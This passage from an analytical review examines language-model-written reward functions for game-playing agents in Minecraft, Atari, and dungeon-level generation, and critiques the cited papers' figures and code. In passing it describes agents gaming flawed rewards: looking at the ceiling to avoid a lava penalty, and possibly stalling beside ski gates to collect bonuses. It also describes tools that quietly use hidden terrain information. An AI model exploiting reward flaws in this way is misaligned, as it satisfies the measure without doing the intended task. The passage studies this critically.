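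They also trained agents to approach other animals and to kill a cow, and compared these agents only with the imitation agent. The success rate rose from 25.0% to 67.3% for approaching pigs, from 23.5% to 60.6% for sheep, from 36.4% to 54.5% for chickens, and from 13.3% to 40.8% for killing a cow.

The paper's average episode lengths are harder to interpret because they include failures. For cows, the average was 1,134 steps with Auto MC-Reward and 1,206 with MineCLIP. If every failed episode ran to the limit of 2,000 steps, the successful ones took about 460 steps with Auto MC-Reward and 230 with MineCLIP. Auto MC-Reward's shorter average would then come from succeeding more often, not from reaching cows faster. But the averages for curiosity and self-imitation are too low to fit that assumption. The curiosity agent succeeded 13.7% of the time, so it would have to average at least 1,726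 steps, but its reported average is 1,477. Either some failed episodes ended early, perhaps in death, or the figures contain mistakes.

### Why the worst agent seldom died

The next table adds distance, deaths and escapes from lava for the diamond task. The last four rows come from an ablation in which Li and colleagues removed parts of their system.

| Agent | Average distance | Died | Escaped lava | Found a diamond |
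|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 102.2 | 55.6% | 46.8% | 38.9% |
| Sparse reward | 16.8 | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4's function, no checks | 75.8 | 58.2% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| With code review | 95.2 | 49.3% | 40.7% | 40.5% |
| With analysis of failures | 130.6 | 47.8% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| With both | 142.8 | 45.2% | 70.0% | 45.2% |

The agent trained on the sparse reward died in only 1.5% of episodes because it hardly went anywhere. It often got stuck looking upwards and couldn't break the blocks around it, and an agent that doesn't dig rarely runs into lava. About 98% of its episodes must have ended because time ran out.

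Deaths per distance travelled is a fairer way to compare the agents that did explore. The imitation agent died about 5.4 times per 1,000 metres and the full system's agent about 3.2 times, a reduction of roughly two fifths. This reduction is better evidence that the full system's agent learned to handle lava than the modest rise in its success rate.

Surprisingly, training on a sparse reward ruined an agent that had been finding diamonds 38.9% of the time. One likely cause is the entropy term in the training objective, which favours less predictable actions. Breaking a block takes about 60 attacks in a row. An agent that attacks with 99% probability at each step completes the sequence 55% of the time, but one that attacks with 95% probability completes it only 5% of the time. With almost no rewards to reinforce digging, a little extra randomness could stop it. Whatever the cause, the sparse-reward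 agent is easy to beat on this task, so the imitation agent is the relevant baseline.

### What the review and the analysis contributed

The agent did worse after training on GPT-4's unchecked reward function (35.1%) than with no reinforcement learning (38.9%), and it escaped lava less often. The first draft of a reward function can therefore harm even an agent that starts out competent.

Code review by the Reward Critic raised the success rate to 40.5%, barely above imitation. The larger gain came from the Trajectory Analyzer, a separate GPT-4 call that reads ten failed episodes, infers what went wrong and suggests changes without seeing the reward code. GPT-4 used its findings to add the lava penalty and the camera fix to the diamond reward function.

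Analysis and review each help less when the other is also used. Analysis adds 8.0 points to unreviewed code but 4.7 to reviewed code, and review adds 5.4 points without analysis but 2.1 with it. This may be because some mistakes can be caught either by reading the code or by watching the agent. Revision also raised success in Wang and colleagues' DoorKey tests.

The Analyzer gets only the last 32 steps of each episode, or 1.6 seconds of play, which is about half the time it takes to break one block. This is long enough to show that an agent died in lava, but too short to show that it was circling a lava pool or never explored new areas. Li and colleagues name both as failures their method can miss.

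### Mining a diamond from the start

In the diamond task above, the agent starts deep underground with an iron pickaxe. Li and colleagues also tested the whole sequence, where the agent must gather wood, make tools, dig down, mine stone and iron, and then mine a diamond. They used model-written rewards to improve the imitation agent's play at four stages: getting logs, cobblestone, iron ore and the diamond.

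In forests, this raised success from 28.8% to 36.5%. On the plains, success rose from 0% to 28.1%. The imitation agent had failed there because it couldn't find enough wood to begin, and fixing that early stage made all the later ones possible.

People divided the task into stages, which kept each reward function short. Zhang and colleagues argue that Text2Reward and Eureka produce complicated functions because they don't split tasks up this way. The ablation covers only the underground search, so it doesn't show how well a single function for the entire sequence would have worked.

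Li and colleagues compare their 36.5% with published results for other systems, and call the comparison rough. The other figures are 0.01% for DreamerV3, 20.0% for VPT, 50.0% for human players and 55.0% for GITM. DreamerV3 learned without recorded play, so its figure mainly shows how much the 153 hours of recordings helped. GITM read a map of the surrounding blocks and acted through hand-written scripts. Auto MC-Reward's agent used only the screen image and its position, but it benefited indirectly from the map because it had learned from GITM's recordings. The comparison with Li and colleagues' own imitation agent is the only one here that holds most things constant.

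### A lava maze and a test of language models

Li and colleagues tested whether the method works in another environment, using two 9×9 MiniGrid rooms, one crossed by a single stream of lava and one by three. Their learning curves show it outperforming the sparse reward in both. They call the experiment preliminary, and they did not compare the method with any other dense reward.

They also compared language models on one revision. Each model had to work out from failed episodes that lava had killed the agent, and add a penalty for it to the reward function. Mistral Medium, which they describe as a small model, did better than GPT-4. This suggests that the method doesn't need the strongest model, but the comparison covered only one easy diagnosis and checked only whether the code contained the penalty. Adding the penalty isn't enough to fix the reward function, since agents responded to it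 by looking at the ceiling.

### How much weight the Minecraft results can bear

Li and colleagues give one success rate for each method and task, without error bars or separate results for different seeds. If they tested each agent in 200 episodes, two equally good agents would differ by at least 6.3 points, the gap between their diamond agent and the imitation agent, about one time in five. With 1,000 episodes, a gap that large would be rare. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs, which was large in MineDojo's own tests.

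Agents trained with Auto MC-Reward beat the imitation agent on all seven short tasks, and the gains on trees and animals are too large to be test noise. The leads over MineCLIP, from 4.7 to 11.4 points, are less certain, as are the differences of two or three points in the ablation.

The method also used more training experience than the methods it was compared with. GPT-4 revised the diamond function at least three times, and each version needs its own training run. If every run lasted the full 256,000 frames, the total was about a million frames, compared with 256,000 for a competing reward. Each run restarted from the imitation agent, so the final agent had no extra training.

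The most important missing comparison is with a simple reward written by a person. GPT-4's code could read the exact distance to every visible type of block, while MineCLIP had only images, so some of the lead may come from better information. In a few minutes, a person could write a function that gives 0.1 for getting nearer to a tree and −0.1 for moving away. If that function also reached 73%, it would show that distance is a good signal for finding trees and that GPT-4 saves only a few minutes of work. No row tests the sign rule either.

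### Minecraft agents in 2026

The 2023 figures are out of date as a measure of how well AI systems play Minecraft. Current agents usually use a general-purpose language model without training it on the game. The model writes programs that control the player through ready-made commands, such as one that finds and mines a given type of block.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They started with nothing in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, and nobody assigned them roles or intervened. The agents wrote and debugged all 2,783 of their programs using Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. They had iron tools after 14 minutes and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. This is a single run, but it goes far beyond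 mining one diamond.

Mineflayer also makes the game easier in a way you can't see from the scores. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mineflayer's search function covers all the terrain the game has loaded, including blocks behind solid rock. An agent can search for diamond ore and walk to a piece it has never seen.

The same agents played Minecraft under two rules to test how much access to hidden information matters. Under the first, the agents and their tools could use only what had been in line of sight or what their own actions had revealed. Under the second, they could read all the loaded terrain. Each language model played five times in each of ten worlds, starting with an empty inventory and with one hour of game time. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs under the first rule and 76% to 94% under the second. The strongest model,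 Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached one in 72% of runs without hidden information, slightly below the 76% that the weakest mid-sized model achieved with it.

Yi and colleagues found that changing only the line-of-sight requirement closed 93% to 96% of the gap in score in two models. Giving hidden information only to the tools, not directly to the model, recovered 70% to 98%. So a system can seem to rely on fair observations while a command it calls uses information from behind walls.

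This makes older comparisons harder to trust too. GITM's 55% came from an agent with a block map, and Auto MC-Reward's 36.5% from one that played from images. Yi and colleagues gave their agents exact block names, vision in every direction and ready-made movement commands. Auto MC-Reward's agent had a narrow view and chose individual movements, but it had trained for a long time on this task. The similar numbers therefore don't show that a 2023 agent plays as well as the mid-sized models of 2026.

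Libraries like Mineflayer provide commands for controlling a Minecraft character, so writing a bot is a better way to play the game than writing a reward function. A reward function makes more sense when no such commands exist and the agent has to learn the movements, as with a robot hand or a game played from screen images.

### Atari games: OCALM

Atari games already have scores, so researchers can withhold the score during training and use it afterwards to judge the agent. Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) did this with four games in *OCALM*. A program read the on-screen objects and their positions, sizes and colours from the console's memory, leaving out anything related to the score. GPT-4 Turbo received the Python classes for these objects and a few sentences about the game.

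The request had three stages. The model first wrote helper functions to check relations between objects, such as whether two collide or whether the chicken in *Freeway* has reached the top of the screen. It then wrote a reward function that could call these helpers. Finally, it adjusted the rewards to lie between −1 and 1. PPO trained agents on this reward function for 10 million frames, with three seeds. The agents saw only greyscale images.

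In a second version, the model wrote the reward function directly, without the relational stage or the separate rescaling stage. The table gives the average game scores. The random and human scores come from earlier research.

| Game | Trained on true score | OCALM | Without relations and rescaling | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 29.6 |
| *Pong* | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
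| *Seaquest* | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 | 20,182 |
| *Skiing* | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 | −4,336 |

In *Freeway* and *Pong*, an agent that never saw the score came close to one trained on it and beat the human average. In *Seaquest*, the agents that never saw the score scored about 59% as much as those trained on it, although Kaufmann and colleagues call them competitive. Both kinds of agent were far below a human player. In *Skiing*, every trained agent did worse than random play.

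The *Pong* figures also conflict with the paper's text, which says the two versions performed equivalently. A score of 16.4 means winning most points and −15.8 means losing most of them, so either the table or the text is wrong.

The zero in *Freeway* comes from a bug. In this game, the agent's chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, and a second chicken belongs to the other player. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the directly written function fails to identify the agent's chicken. Fixing this would probably not have been enough. The code treats an increase in the chicken's vertical position as upward movement and rewards it, but vertical positions on this screen get smaller towards the top. If the change is calculated in the usual way, moving up one pixel lowers the reward by about 0.019 and moving down one pixel raises it by 0.006. Climbing 160 pixels would lower the reward by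 about 3 in total, while the bonus for reaching the top is 0.5.

The successful *Freeway* function also has a flaw. At every step, it gives a reward of up to 0.1 for how high the chicken is, instead of rewarding only upward progress. A game lasts a little over two minutes, so 32 crossings take about 60 decisions each. At γ = 0.99, an agent near the top can expect a return of about 6.6 if it keeps crossing, but would get about 9 if it could wait safely just below the top. Like the cow function in Auto MC-Reward, this one seems to favour not finishing. The agents still learned to finish, which may be because moving up always brings an immediate gain.

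In *Skiing*, a similar flaw may have seriously hurt the agent's performance. The helper that checks whether the skier has passed between two flags compares only their horizontal positions, so it can report a pass while the gate is still far down the slope. If the reward function gives its gate bonus of 0.5 whenever this happens, a skier can stop in line with a gate and collect the bonus at every step. Scores near −30,000 are consistent with an agent that barely descends. The true score isn't easy to learn from in this game either, so the faulty helper may not be the only reason for the low scores.

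The ablation removes the relational and rescaling stages together, as Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show which of them helped. The direct version's printed functions for *Freeway* and *Pong* also limit rewards to between −1 and 1, which suggests that rescaling was not the main difference in those games. In *Seaquest*, the two functions differ in what they reward. The direct one gives nothing for shooting sharks, and it detects a collision only if a particular corner of one object lies inside the other.

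Each version of each game also has only one reward function. The three seeds show how much training varies, but not how often GPT-4 Turbo would write a good function. The 32-point gap in *Freeway* might disappear if the model wrote the direct function again without the bug. Testing whether asking for relations reduces such bugs would require dozens of functions of each kind, most of which could be checked without training an agent.

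### Building game levels: PCGRLLM

An agent can also learn to design game levels. In *PCGRLLM*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) trained agents to build dungeons on a 16×16 grid by changing one tile at a time. A language model wrote the reward function based on a short story. In one story, the player has to fetch a key, meeting bats on the way, and then leave through a door, and the other story adds spiders.

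Baek and colleagues refine the reward function in two loops. In the inner loop, called self-alignment, an agent acts at random for an episode, and a program reports the average reward, its spread and the share of steps with no reward. The language model then adjusts the weights in its reward code, up to five times. In the outer loop, PPO trains an agent on the function for 50 million steps. The language model looks at the levels this agent builds, picks one problem and revises the function. They ran six rounds of the outer loop.

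To score a level, a program finds the player's route to the key and the door and records which of three types of monster appear near the route. Accuracy is the share of the three types whose presence or absence matches the story. If the story mentions only bats but the route passes both bats and scorpions, the level scores 0.67. By this formula, a level with no monsters would also score 0.67 for that story. The first functions averaged as little as 0.03, so the program presumably gives 0 to levels that the player can't complete.

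The table gives average accuracy over both stories, five runs and three ways of choosing which earlier function to revise.

| Language model | First function | With self-alignment | With feedback | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.187 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.251 | 0.289 | 0.260 | 0.406 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 415% and 40% over self-alignment alone, which was the researchers' earlier method (ChatPCG). The 415% figure is for GPT-4o, using a version of the system with feedback alone. Accuracy rose from 0.045 to 0.187, which is 4.15 times as high, so the gain is about 316%, and the final accuracy is still poor. The 40% figure is correct and is for Llama, whose accuracy rose from 0.289 to 0.406 using the version with both loops.

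The GPT-4o result depends heavily on when the process stops. The best variant, which returned to the highest-scoring function so far instead of always revising the latest one, had accuracies of 0.028, 0.172, 0.259, 0.124, 0.113 and 0.329 over the six rounds. After five rounds, the average over all three variants would have been about 0.083, less than twice the score with self-alignment alone.

Self-alignment sets the size of rewards by showing the model some numbers, whereas Auto MC-Reward uses a rule. It helped Llama but lowered GPT-4o's score when combined with feedback. In one printed exchange, the random agent's average reward was −647, and the model responded mainly by increasing weights, including those on several penalties. That would tend to push the average further from zero, which may be one reason for the lower score.

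The content of the feedback mattered more than revision itself. General advice unrelated to the levels left GPT-4o's accuracy at about 0.03, while comments on the actual levels raised it to 0.156. Feedback raised average accuracy from 0.030 to 0.203 when the route-finding program graded the levels, but accuracy fell from 0.084 to 0.044 when the model graded them itself, because the search built on the wrong functions.

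A later version of the paper is better evidence than the earlier one because it tests four scenarios and reports spreads and significance tests. With Llama, the full system raised the average score from 0.226 to 0.598 when it always revised the latest function. The variant that had worked best with GPT-4o showed a smaller gain, which could be due to chance. Baek and colleagues also compared the generated rewards with human-written ones. The human-written rewards did better in the two scenarios that combine several conditions, and the generated rewards did better in the two that mainly concern the level's layout. People seem to have been better at balancing competing reward terms, which is hard for a language model to do in advance.

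### Other uses in games

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) cites a self-correcting reward method that raised success on a car-racing task from 9% to 74%. It also points out that if a language model is used only during training, the agent can't adjust to a particular opponent afterward, however good its reward was. The project therefore keeps querying the language model while its combat agents play, although reward code was meant to avoid such repeated queries.

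*SCALAR* (2026) gives the language model a larger role in training than Auto MC-Reward did by having it specify whole skills, including what must be true before each skill starts, what should be true when it ends, and how the skills depend on one another. In Auto MC-Reward's diamond sequence, people supplied that structure and GPT-4 wrote rewards for the parts.
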